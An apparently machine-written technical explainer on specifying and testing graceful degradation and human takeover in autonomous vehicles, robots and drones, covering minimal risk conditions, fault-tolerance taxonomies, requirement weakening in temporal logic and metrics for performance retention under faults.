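# Testing graceful degradation and human interaction in autonomous systems

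## What graceful degradation and human-autonomy interaction mean

Graceful degradation is a controlled loss of function. When parts of a system fail or conditions exceed its limits, it gives up less important functions first and those that protect people last. Human-autonomy interaction is the exchange of information, requests, corrections and control between an autonomous system (a machine or program that acts without step-by-step human direction) and the people who supervise, use or encounter it. Two delivery robots on a pavement might behave identically until each loses its main sensor, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects. One then continues at full speed, steering by readings that no longer match what is in front of it. The other slows to a crawl using its remaining cameras, tells its supervisor which part failed, and stops against a wall, out of people's way.

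### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for what went wrong inside the robots comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. In the robot, a cracked solder joint is a fault that lies dormant until a bump in the pavement jolts it open. The frozen distance reading that results is an error. A failure occurs only if the robot acts on that reading and runs into someone. Many errors never lead to a failure, and a designer can use the interval between error and failure to prevent it.

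A service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification itself was wrong. For example, a robot that stops in the middle of a cycle lane has failed even if it followed its specification.

Failure can also be partial, with some functions stopping while others continue. Avižienis and colleagues call the resulting state a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service. Graceful degradation lies between fault tolerance and brittleness. A fault-tolerant system continues to deliver correct service despite a fault, and its users notice nothing. For example, a robot with two scanners loses one and keeps its speed and route. A gracefully degrading system delivers less, in an order that someone chose beforehand. A brittle system performs acceptably up to some limit and then collapses. (Automotive engineers use finer distinctions between fail-operational,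 fail-degraded and fail-safe systems.) These labels only make sense relative to a particular fault. The same robot might tolerate the loss of a scanner, degrade gracefully when rain blurs its cameras, and be brittle when its map is wrong.

Tolerance carries a danger, because spare parts that hide every fault also hide what *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* calls a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". If the robot with two scanners loses one and no alert goes out, its supervisor has no reason to send it for repair, and it has no spare when the other fails. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with error detection. Detection matters even more in a system without spares, because a robot can't slow down in response to a fault that produces no signal inside it. The robot that carried on at full speed may have suffered a silent failure,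 which is a failure that produces no error signal and so no warning to either the system or the person.

### From computers to machines that move

Using redundancy to guard against faults is older than electronics. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same calculation to separate computers (the word then meant people), preferably working by different methods. Avižienis and colleagues trace this approach from Lardner to the first electronic machines of the late 1940s and 1950s, whose parts were so unreliable that engineers ran calculations in duplicate and compared the answers, or in triplicate and took a vote. John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and others developed the theory of building reliable circuits from unreliable components. In 1967 Avižienis combined this use of redundancy to mask faults with error detection, diagnosis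 and recovery, and called the result fault-tolerant systems.

Much of that toolkit relies on options that a moving machine doesn't have. A computer can recover from an error by rolling back to a state saved before the error, but a van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has no such state to return to. Many computers can also fail acceptably by halting, but a van that halts may be in a lane of traffic.

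*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes what applying the older ideas to autonomous systems would involve. It lists three sources of disturbance: natural failures of hardware and software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the physical world and from people. Unexpected inputs are the difficult addition because they can disrupt a machine even when nothing in it has broken. One example is a group of drones that carries medical supplies to places with poor roads. People assign the drones their tasks and refill them, patients' needs change over short periods, and users vary in technical skill. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but the example illustrates how much people affect whether the supplies arrive.

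### Terms from road vehicles

Most of the vocabulary comes from automated driving. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering standards body SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which designers intend a system to work. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can also be unclear. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may handle a short stretch of worn paint by using its map and following the vehicle ahead, but then have to ask the driver to take over when the next worn stretch is longer.

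Fallback occurs when normal operation cannot continue because something has failed or the vehicle has left its domain. Either a person takes over or the system brings itself to a lower-risk state. For a vehicle, that state is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre. The simplest versions are a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and ISO (2024) has published test procedures for both. The UN's draft regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

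When a system needs a human driver to resume control, it issues a transition demand, which SAE calls a "request to intervene." A takeover is the driver resuming control. SAE defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most here. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain but may need a person to perform the fallback. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person.

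The person does not have to be in the vehicle. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or confirmation to a system that keeps control of the vehicle's movement. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and clears the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. The two can look alike from a control room, but if the radio link drops, a remotely driven vehicle loses its driver, while a remotely assisted vehicle loses access to advice but still controls its own movement.

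These terms fit other machines imperfectly. A drone can't hover indefinitely, so its nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is usually a landing. A software agent can halt at any moment, but doing so may leave only half of a company's files moved.

### Why the two properties belong together

SAE describes a Level 3 vehicle that loses one of its radars and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The vehicle issues a request to intervene, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person in the driver's seat gets ready to take over. This is graceful degradation by design, but it relies on a person to complete it. If that person is asleep, the vehicle can do only what it can manage alone, which in SAE's account may be a controlled stop in its current path.

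The person also depends on the system to report some faults. A driver can feel a burst tyre through the steering and respond without a warning, but can't feel a radar fail. With faults like the radar failure, the driver relies entirely on the warning, and a late warning is not much better than none.

The remote operator and the vehicle's own fallback can fail at the same time. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site it wasn't designed to drive through. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection degrades partway through. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the vehicle can't perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre because it is outside its own operational design domain. It might hit a construction worker, or brake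 as hard as it can and be hit from behind. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They tried various braking rates and reaction times and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition on its own.

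Good results from separate tests of graceful degradation and human interaction can therefore be misleading. A fault trial with an expert test driver who never looks away from the road reveals little about how an ordinary owner would respond. Testing ordinary owners is also of little use if every warning in the experiment arrives on time but the actual vehicle sometimes fails without warning.

### Why designers took both for granted

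This is partly because of how people write requirements. A functional specification describes what a system is for, so it mostly covers how the system behaves when it works. Avižienis and colleagues want a further specification that states how often and how severely the system may fail, for named classes of fault and a given environment of use. Without it, no requirement covers behaviour under faults. Remotely operated vehicles are a current example. According to Brettin and colleagues, companies choose where to operate them mainly on network performance, although it is almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. Choosing locations this way does not specify what the vehicle does when the link drops.

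Designers have also assumed that a human would be there. SAE says Level 3 driving "assumes that a fallback-ready user is available". It assigns roles by how the system is designed, not by how people behave, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver. This is reasonable in a taxonomy, and SAE is explicit that the document imposes no requirements. But a safety argument shouldn't treat the definition as a finding about people, because how well they monitor automation has to be established by experiment. Some regulators have begun to drop the assumption. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 under which a Level 3 system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre itself if the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

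Trials can also miss failures simply because the failures are rare. If a robot's main sensor fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a 500-hour trial is 1 − e^(−500/10,000), or about 5%. If the supervisor is also distracted a tenth of the time, independently of the sensor, the chance that the trial includes a sensor failure during a distraction is about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for any rare fault, and the combination of fault and inattention is the case that most needs testing. A clean trial record is almost equally likely for either of the two delivery robots.

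### What makes a property testable

A test can refute the claim that a robot degrades gracefully only when the claim specifies a condition, an observable response, and a threshold beyond which the response counts as a failure.

The threshold is the part most often left out, as with the minimal risk condition. According to SAE, the way a Level 4 vehicle reaches this condition depends on the failure and the circumstances, and the vehicle may simply stop in its current path. A contributor to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that if the condition is whatever state the system can reach at the time, the system always reaches it, so any vehicle that reliably stops, anywhere, would qualify as Level 4.

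The proposed remedy was to split the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including those of its driving system. The "expected" condition is the best state it could reach if the driving system's own limitations were ignored. Suppose three vehicles each stop in a live traffic lane, one because its driveshaft broke, another because a blizzard blocked the road, and the third because it hit a deer and lost critical sensors. No driving system could have done better with the broken driveshaft or in the blizzard, so the attainable and expected conditions are the same. After hitting the deer, the third vehicle could still have rolled to an available shoulder, but its driving system could no longer tell whether the way was clear. Stopping in the lane may have been the best available choice, but it was still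 a failure, whether or not anyone deserves blame. An acknowledged difficulty with the proposal is that someone must draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it isn't obvious on which side a brake actuator belongs.

The same gap has reappeared in the UN rules. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The possible end states range from stopping in the lane to finding the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an April 2026 comment in which SAE notes that the text neither defines an unsafe stop location nor requires anyone to report a stop in one. There is a decent case for flexibility because the best place to stop depends on the road, but the Stanford proposal shows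 that a standard can allow for this and still be specific enough for a vehicle to fail it.

A testable version for the delivery robot might have an engineer disconnect the laser scanner while the robot is travelling at full speed. The robot must slow to a crawl within two seconds, get an alert naming the scanner to the supervisor within five seconds, and stop within 20 metres, clear of the road, the cycle lane and any doorway. Missing any one of these is a failure. The supervisor's performance needs a testable requirement too. For example, a supervisor in charge of eight robots must pick out the right one and send a suitable instruction within 30 seconds in at least 19 trials out of 20. A robot that passes has only met its specification. Validation, which means gathering evidence that a system does what its users and the public need in real use, includes checking that the specification contains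 the right requirements.

That evidence comes from mathematical theory, fault injection (engineers cause faults on purpose and observe the response), experiments with human operators, official tests and the records of deployed systems. Fault injection lets engineers study rare faults without waiting for them to occur, but it covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. Deployment records include problems nobody anticipated, but usually after someone has encountered them on the road.

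## Writing the properties as requirements that a system can fail

The delivery robot's requirement covers a single fault, a disconnected scanner. A real robot can have hundreds of different faults, sometimes several at once, and the right response varies. An overheating battery calls for an immediate stop, while a headlight that fails at noon only needs repair. Engineers need agreed names for the kinds of response before they can write thresholds for all these faults.

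### Classes of response to a fault

The terms "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe" have long had no agreed meanings. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many papers on automated vehicles use the terms without defining them, and that others give conflicting definitions. Some authors call a system fail-operational only if it keeps working in full, while others require just enough function to reach a stop. A carmaker and a supplier could therefore agree on a "fail-operational" brake but expect different levels of function from it.

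Stolte and colleagues sort responses by four questions, asked in this order:

1. Is a fault present?
2. Can the system maintain a safe state, which they define as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk"?
3. Does it still provide its specified function?
4. Does it perform at least as well as a fault-free system should (its nominal performance)?

For each combination of faults f, they express the second and third answers as a single number, o(f). It is 1 if the system is safe and still provides its function, 0 if it is safe but has stopped providing it, and −1 if it is unsafe.

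| Class | o(f) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Function has ceased |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Irrelevant |

A class such as fail-operational applies to a system together with a particular combination of faults. To call a whole car fail-operational, its maker would have to know every possible combination, and the label would be false if even one were not covered. Carmakers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves combinations of two or more faults unclassified.

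The same fault can also fall into different classes at different levels of a machine. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a Level 4 vehicle with a separate emergency-stop system called Safe Halt. The normal driving software plans both the route ahead and an emergency path to a stopping place. If a fault leaves that software unable to keep the vehicle safe, the software is fail-unsafe as a component, with o(f) = −1. A selector then switches to Safe Halt, which follows the emergency path and sets the vehicle's speed using an independent obstacle-detection system. The vehicle stops, so it is fail-safe under the same fault, with o(f) = 0 at vehicle level. This works only if the selector is fail-operational.

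The performance that remains after a failure can also differ between a component and the system that contains it. In a steer-by-wire system, electric motors turn the wheels with no mechanical link to a steering wheel. If one of two motors fails by losing torque and turns freely, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the design calls for, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

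Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tried the taxonomy in the series development of a real product, and that faults in complex systems may not come in the discrete units it assumes. For example, dirt builds up gradually on a camera. The taxonomy also assumes an adequate specification, so a robot with sound hardware and an outdated map has no fault to classify. The "fail-degraded" class includes both a car that can still do 100 kilometres an hour and one that can barely do 10, so deciding whether the loss was graceful requires a finer scale.

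### Specifications that give way in a chosen order

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, replaced the single specification with a family of them, called a relaxation lattice. Each member corresponds to a set of constraints, and specifications with fewer constraints permit more behaviours. The program must show its preferred behaviour while it can satisfy the strongest set. If a fault makes that impossible, it falls back to a weaker set, which also permits behaviours that are "undesired but tolerated".

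Suppose a dispatch computer gives delivery robots jobs from a queue that holds A, B and C, with A the oldest. The "oldest first" constraint forbids sending out a job while an older one has not yet gone out, and the "no repeats" constraint forbids sending out the same job twice. The two constraints produce four specifications, which permit the following sequences for the next three dispatches.

| Constraints in force | Permitted sequences | Number |
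|---|---|---|
| Both | ABC | 1 |
| Oldest first only | AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, ABC | 5 |
| No repeats only | ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA | 6 |
| Neither | Any | 27 |

Neither of the two middle specifications is stronger than the other, so a designer has to choose between them. If the network splits and two dispatch computers lose contact, either might send out a job that the other has already sent. A designer who decided beforehand that a wasted trip is better than a forgotten customer would drop "no repeats" during the split and keep "oldest first". The sequence ABA then passes during the split but fails at any other time. BAC fails either way, because B went out before A.

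Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashed sites, split networks, values read too soon after someone wrote them, and security breaches. In one case, a program takes the oldest unlocked item from a queue because another program has locked the oldest item.

A weaker specification can be useful even when nothing has broken. *Relaxation for Efficient Asynchronous Queues* (2025) describes a shared queue with looser ordering, in which most removals finish after only local computation, so users can trade order for speed. Because this is a legitimate design choice rather than degradation, a test of graceful degradation has to check what triggered the weaker behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

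### Scoring behaviour over time

A constraint on a queue either holds or doesn't, but requirements for moving machines involve quantities and deadlines, and it matters how far the machine misses them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. A signal is a set of values that change with time, such as a drone's altitude and speed. The basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and the logic combines them using "not", "and" and operators for time. "Always(a, b): φ" means that the statement φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now. "Eventually(a, b): φ" means that φ holds at some moment in that window. "φ until(a, b) ψ" means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the window and φ holds until then.

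A requirement written this way also has a robustness score, ρ, which is positive when behaviour satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The rules build the score up from the parts:

- ρ(x > c) = x − c.
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ and ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(always(a, b): φ) is the lowest value that ρ(φ) takes in the window.
- ρ(eventually(a, b): φ) is the highest value that ρ(φ) takes in the window.

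*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that needs more than 100 newtons of thrust for the next second, written as always(0, 1): thrust > 100. Its thrusters deliver 110 newtons at the start and 80 a second later. The score at each moment is the thrust minus the requirement, so the scores are 10 and −20. "Always" takes the lower score, so ρ = −20 and the vehicle fails. Against a weaker requirement of 70 newtons, the scores are 40 and 10, so ρ = 10 and it passes. The paper defines the degree of weakening as the difference between the two values of ρ, here 10 − (−20) = 30.

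The scores have units. When a requirement joins thrust and distance with "and", the rule compares newtons with metres, so the result depends on how the engineer scaled them.

### An underwater vehicle with an adjustable deadline

Chu and Garlan treat graceful degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement, and recovery as strengthening it again. Their vehicle follows a pipeline along the seabed and must stay close enough to see it. When visibility falls below 20 metres, the vehicle has 5 seconds to get within 10 metres of the pipe:

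if visibility < 20, then eventually(0, 5): distance < 10

A fast dive is risky in very murky water, so the designers accept a longer deadline there, up to a limit of 15 seconds. The 5-second deadline is the optimal requirement and the 15-second deadline is the minimal one. The vehicle may use any deadline in between.

Suppose the vehicle is 18 metres from the pipe when the water clouds over, and can safely approach at 1 metre per second (these figures are invented). After 5 seconds it is still 13 metres away, so the original deadline scores 10 − 13 = −3. The vehicle comes within 10 metres just after 8 seconds, so minimal weakening means choosing a deadline only slightly longer than 8 seconds. The vehicle would easily meet a 15-second deadline, but that would weaken the requirement more than necessary. Chu and Garlan's planner predicts the results of possible actions from a model of the vehicle's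 motion, then chooses the deadline and the actions together to weaken the requirement as little as possible. When the water clears, it searches for the strongest requirement the vehicle can meet, stopping at the original 5-second deadline.

In theory, the vehicle should weaken a requirement whenever its surroundings could prevent it from meeting that requirement, whatever it does. Checking for this continually would take too much computing, so the planner checks only after designated events, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility. A silent failure produces no such event, so the vehicle would keep trying to meet a requirement it cannot meet.

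Chu and Garlan used 100 randomly generated simulations with low visibility and thruster failures to compare their planner with TOMASys, an existing framework whose responses designers fix in advance. The TOMASys version always dives a preset distance when it loses sight of the pipe. The new planner inspected 86.1 metres of pipeline on average, against 49.6 metres for TOMASys. It also had higher total robustness scores, measured against the minimal requirement, with roughly double the total for visibility. The distance it inspected varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7 metres against 23.3, but slightly less relative to the average.

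These results show that the method can work, but not how much of the gain comes from weakening requirements. Unlike the baseline, the new planner also predicts the effects of its actions, and Chu and Garlan credit both features for the gain. A fairer test would include a version that predicts but keeps its deadlines fixed. The motion model also leaves out water currents, and the planner added an average of 0.35 seconds to a 0.5-second control cycle, which would be far too slow for a car.

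### Learning which requirement to weaken

In Chu and Garlan's method, a designer supplies the range of acceptable deadlines. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that searches for a weaker requirement automatically. It starts from a model of a worn system and a time limit that the system no longer meets. A program called a model checker searches the model for behaviour that breaks the requirement, and the algorithm uses these counterexamples to adjust the limit. It ends with the strongest version of the requirement that holds, or finds that none exists. For example, a lift that used to arrive within 30 seconds of a call may be able to guarantee only 60 seconds once its motor is worn.

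*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the machine is sound but an assumption about its surroundings turns out to be false. It starts with software that generates a controller from a list of assumptions and guarantees. The controller provably keeps the guarantees as long as the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the controller's behavior.

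One of their cases is a pump in a coal mine. It must run whenever the water is high, and must be off whenever methane reaches a dangerous level, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If the sensors detect both, no controller can keep both guarantees. The simplest repair is to delete one of them. Without the methane guarantee, the new controller keeps the pump on permanently, even when there is methane; without the water guarantee, it leaves the pump off while the mine floods. A narrower repair changes the first guarantee to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane", which gives up the original behaviour only when high water and methane occur together.

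Georgescu and colleagues used five standard case studies to compare an algorithm that learns such repairs with one that only deletes. By their measure, the learned specification was better in all five. In the case study on controlling access to a shared data channel on a chip, the deleting algorithm dropped a guarantee unnecessarily. The designers had assumed that the channel is never locked. Assuming instead that it always unlocks eventually was enough to keep every guarantee.

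The search is slow. For the mine pump it went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications, so for now engineers would have to run it in advance for failures they can foresee. The ranking of specifications is also purely logical. One that keeps more of the original guarantees ranks above one that keeps fewer, regardless of whether an explosion is worse than a flood. Graceful degradation means that the functions that protect people are the last to be lost, so someone has to specify that order.

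### Three requirements for the human side

Requirements about people can take the same form, with a preferred version, a weaker version and a stated trigger for moving from one to the other. The table gives three such requirements for a Level 3 car on a motorway. The numbers are placeholders because only experiments with drivers can supply real ones.

| | Preferred | Weakest acceptable |
|---|---|---|
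| Warning time | The transition demand starts at least 10 seconds before automated driving ends | 5 seconds, for sudden faults on an agreed list |
| Information shown | Within 1 second, the display gives the action needed, the time left and the function that failed | The action needed, if the main display has failed |
| Nobody answers | After 10 seconds without a takeover, the car stops outside all traffic lanes within a further 60 seconds | It stops in its lane with hazard lights on and calls for help, if it can't reach a shoulder or exit |

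Let the warning time w be the number of seconds since the takeover demand began, or zero if there was none. The preferred version requires w > 10 whenever automated driving ends without a takeover, so its score is w − 10. A warning of 7 seconds scores −3 against this version and 2 against the weaker one. A silent failure gives w = 0 and fails both by the widest possible margin. A car that constantly demanded a takeover would score very well, so a second requirement must limit unnecessary demands.

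The information requirement works like Herlihy and Wing's queue, because the display drops items in an order chosen beforehand. But this requirement tests only the display. Testing whether drivers understand what they see requires a second threshold, such as at least 19 out of 20 ordinary drivers beginning the correct action within 5 seconds. A remote operator needs much more information. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list reliable live data on the vehicle's technical state, its interior and its surroundings, along with a stable connection and enough time to act. If the vehicle can't send the data, the operator has to get it elsewhere.

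The third requirement has to hold with the driver asleep and the radio link dead, so the stop can't depend on either. Brettin and colleagues report that under BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, a vehicle should have enough on-board self-driving ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails. The standard describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios", so the table lists a stop in the lane only as the weakest acceptable response.

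### Weakening a requirement until anything passes

One objection to letting designers weaken a requirement is that they can keep weakening it until the system passes. This is logically correct. Georgescu and colleagues point out that replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" formally solves their problem, but the resulting specification permits any behaviour. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) made a similar complaint about data storage in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, writing that any system can claim to degrade gracefully simply by not shutting down completely.

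The usual reply is to set a minimum requirement beforehand. Zhou and colleagues did this for storage systems that keep old versions of files. When the latest version is missing, the system may show an older state, but that state must reflect a coherent part of what happened. Suppose a software collection includes two unrelated packages, one updated in January and March and the other in February and April, and the March version of the first is lost. Under their strictest specification, users see everything as it stood in February. Under a looser one, users can see the January version of the first package with the April version of the second. Neither specification allows users to see half of a single update. Zhou and colleagues also count the operations missing from the state users see, so that two systems that both meet the minimum requirement can still be compared.

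For Chu and Garlan's vehicle, the floor is the 15-second deadline. A vehicle that takes 16 seconds has failed, however bad the water. Their planner found no solution in less than 2% of planning cycles, and one remedy they suggest is to widen the range of permitted requirements. That is reasonable during early design. Once testing has begun, it would lower the floor, as the objection predicts, so a cycle with no solution should count as a failure.

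Automatic weakening has the same limit. The algorithm of Andrew and colleagues can establish that a worn lift guarantees arrival within 60 seconds. If the result were 10 minutes, it would describe the lift just as correctly but be useless to someone waiting for it. The minimum standard has to come from what people need, so someone other than the designer should have a say in it. A manufacturer could still set it too low, but fixing it in advance gives regulators and customers a number to dispute before anyone gets hurt.

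Some requirements shouldn't weaken at all. Chu and Garlan consider their method a poor fit for hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance. A system can often keep a hard requirement by giving up something else. For example, a car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v + v²/10 metres to stop. Sensors that reach 150 metres allow about 34 metres per second, or roughly 120 kilometres an hour. If a fault cuts their reach to 60 metres, the car can still meet the same requirement by keeping to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Brettin and colleagues describe a similar earlier proposal by Colwell and colleagues, in which a car with a shortened detection range continues to drive within a restricted version of its operational design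 domain.

### Whether a stopped vehicle is safe

For many faults the floor is a stop, so it matters whether stopping is safe. Standards have disagreed about whether a minimal risk condition is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues note that a 2021 draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, treated them as the same. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues agree with the report, because "minimal" compares a condition only with the alternatives available at the time. For example, the least dangerous place a damaged car can reach may still be the middle lane of a motorway at night.

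The distinction changes how the taxonomy classifies a car. If stopping there poses an unreasonable risk, then o(f) = −1 and the car is fail-unsafe, even if every part of its fallback worked as designed. Stolte and colleagues classify their Level 4 vehicle as fail-safe only by presuming a proof that its stopped condition is a safe state, and they leave that proof to future research. The Stanford proposal to separate attainable from expected conditions doesn't establish that a stop is safe either, because it compares the stop with what a better driving system could have achieved, and on some roads even the best possible stop is too dangerous.

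The case for stopping is that a vehicle that can't see or steer properly is usually more dangerous moving than standing still, and that regulators need a default that works for faults nobody foresaw. Kröger and Brettin accept that a hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, and that an in-lane stop is less risky on a city street, where speeds are lower and drivers expect to meet stationary cars. They object to treating the stop as the end of the problem, because a shoulder that was safe when the vehicle stopped may not be safe once the traffic changes.

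Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is, and how long someone takes to resolve it. Multiplying these together gives a rough measure of the added risk. To take invented figures, suppose a car stops in a motorway lane once every 5,000 hours of driving, runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of a serious collision for each minute it stands there, and waits 30 minutes for help. Such stops add about 6 serious collisions per 100 million hours of driving. Clearing the car in 10 minutes reduces that to 2. A requirement that covers only how risky the stopped position is would leave out how often cars stop and how long they stay there.

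Kröger and Brettin also suggest excluding a road from a vehicle's operational design domain if a minimal risk manoeuvre there would leave the vehicle in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive the road well. Brettin and colleagues' proposal for remote operation is based on the same idea. Excluding these roads shrinks the service area, and long bridges and tunnels without a shoulder would be among the first excluded. Another option is to let a damaged vehicle continue to a better stopping place, but this exposes everyone to a faulty moving vehicle for longer. Choosing between these options requires estimating the risk of each. Kröger and Brettin give no such estimates, and they describe their ranking of the options as illustrative.

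### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Chu and Garlan's underwater vehicle returns to its original deadline by itself when the water clears. For road vehicles, Kröger and Brettin found that rules and standards cover in some detail how a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, but hardly cover how it leaves. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. The ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. Neither specifies what should happen if the cause remains or the vehicle is only partly fit, for instance because it has lost its backup power supply.

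Once a vehicle has stopped, a remote operator can send it back into traffic, leave it where it is, or have it limp to a better spot. The right choice depends on why it stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons, including hardware faults, lost radio links, flash ice, violent passengers and events that no designer considered. If the vehicle stopped because of heavy rain that has since passed, it may be able to rejoin traffic, although pulling out from a standstill onto a fast motorway has its own dangers. If a steering fault stopped it in a live lane, moving it to the shoulder could reduce the risk, but it could also swerve into a faster lane. The radio link could also drop during the move, and drivers who have got used to a stationary vehicle may not expect it to move.

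For five of the reasons, Kröger and Brettin drew up trees of yes-or-no questions in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight experts. Many branches ended with the vehicle temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. In other branches, the operator had to choose between staying in an unacceptable position and making an unacceptable manoeuvre. The trees are structured expert opinion and don't show how often such cases occur, but one plausible case is enough to expose a gap in a specification.

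The operator is also poorly placed to decide. The call may come suddenly after a long quiet period, while other vehicles need attention, and the main source of information is the vehicle that has just failed. A requirement for recovery should therefore cover the person and the organisation as well as the machine. In signal temporal logic, one version for a car on a hard shoulder could be:

stationary until(0, 900) ((cause cleared and self-check passed and operator confirms) or recovery crew in charge)

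The car fails if it moves before either condition is met. The requirement also fails if neither condition is met within 15 minutes, but then the fault lies not with the car but with whoever was supposed to send the crew.

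## Measuring degradation and deciding how many trials are enough

A car that waits on a hard shoulder until its recovery crew arrives has met its requirement once. Before anyone relies on it to do so again, engineers need measurements they can compare across faults and enough trials to rule out luck.

### How much performance is left

A system's retention is the share of its fault-free performance that it keeps under a fault. If a delivery robot completes 90 of 100 trips normally and 63 of 100 with a dirty camera, its retention is 63/90, or 70%. Some researchers report the loss instead, here 30%, and call it the normalised performance drop.

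Either figure should be reported with the raw scores. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated teams of four robots that received their waypoints by radio. The teams reached 96.7% of the waypoints with perfect communication but only 2.5% when their information went 20 steps without an update, a relative drop of 97.4%. A team with no radio wandered at random and reached 3.6% of its waypoints regardless of the channel's condition, so its drop was zero, the best possible score.

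A single retention figure also covers only one strength of fault. A curve of performance against severity covers a range, and its shape separates graceful degradation from brittleness. Here are two imaginary robots:

| Fault severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, retention | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Robot B, retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

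The two robots have the same average score and the same area under the curve, which Bansal and Gangwani suggest as a one-number summary. But robot A loses 20 points at each step, while robot B loses all 100 between severity 2 and severity 3. Robot B is the better machine if conditions never get worse than severity 2. If they might, its supervisor gets no warning before it stops working. Reporting the largest drop between neighbouring levels, 20 points for A and 100 for B, shows this difference.

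Real systems show the same pattern. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models performed simulated tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave, under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. π0.5 had the highest overall retention of the seven, at 64.6%, and TBD-VLA was close behind at 62.3%. But as motion blur grew stronger, π0.5 fell from 67.0% to 35.6% to 0.5%, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68%.

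The apparent steepness of a curve depends on which severity levels testers choose. The three blur settings smeared the image over 5, 9 and 15 pixels, and different settings would have given a different slope. Testing more levels helps locate the point where performance collapses. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) uses five evenly spaced levels for worn joints, heavy payloads and heat-related drift, and reports that the rate of decline differs between the three. Overall averages also depend on weighting. Ten of the 22 disturbances that Chen and colleagues applied affect vision and only two affect the surroundings, so vision counts five times as much as the surroundings in the total.

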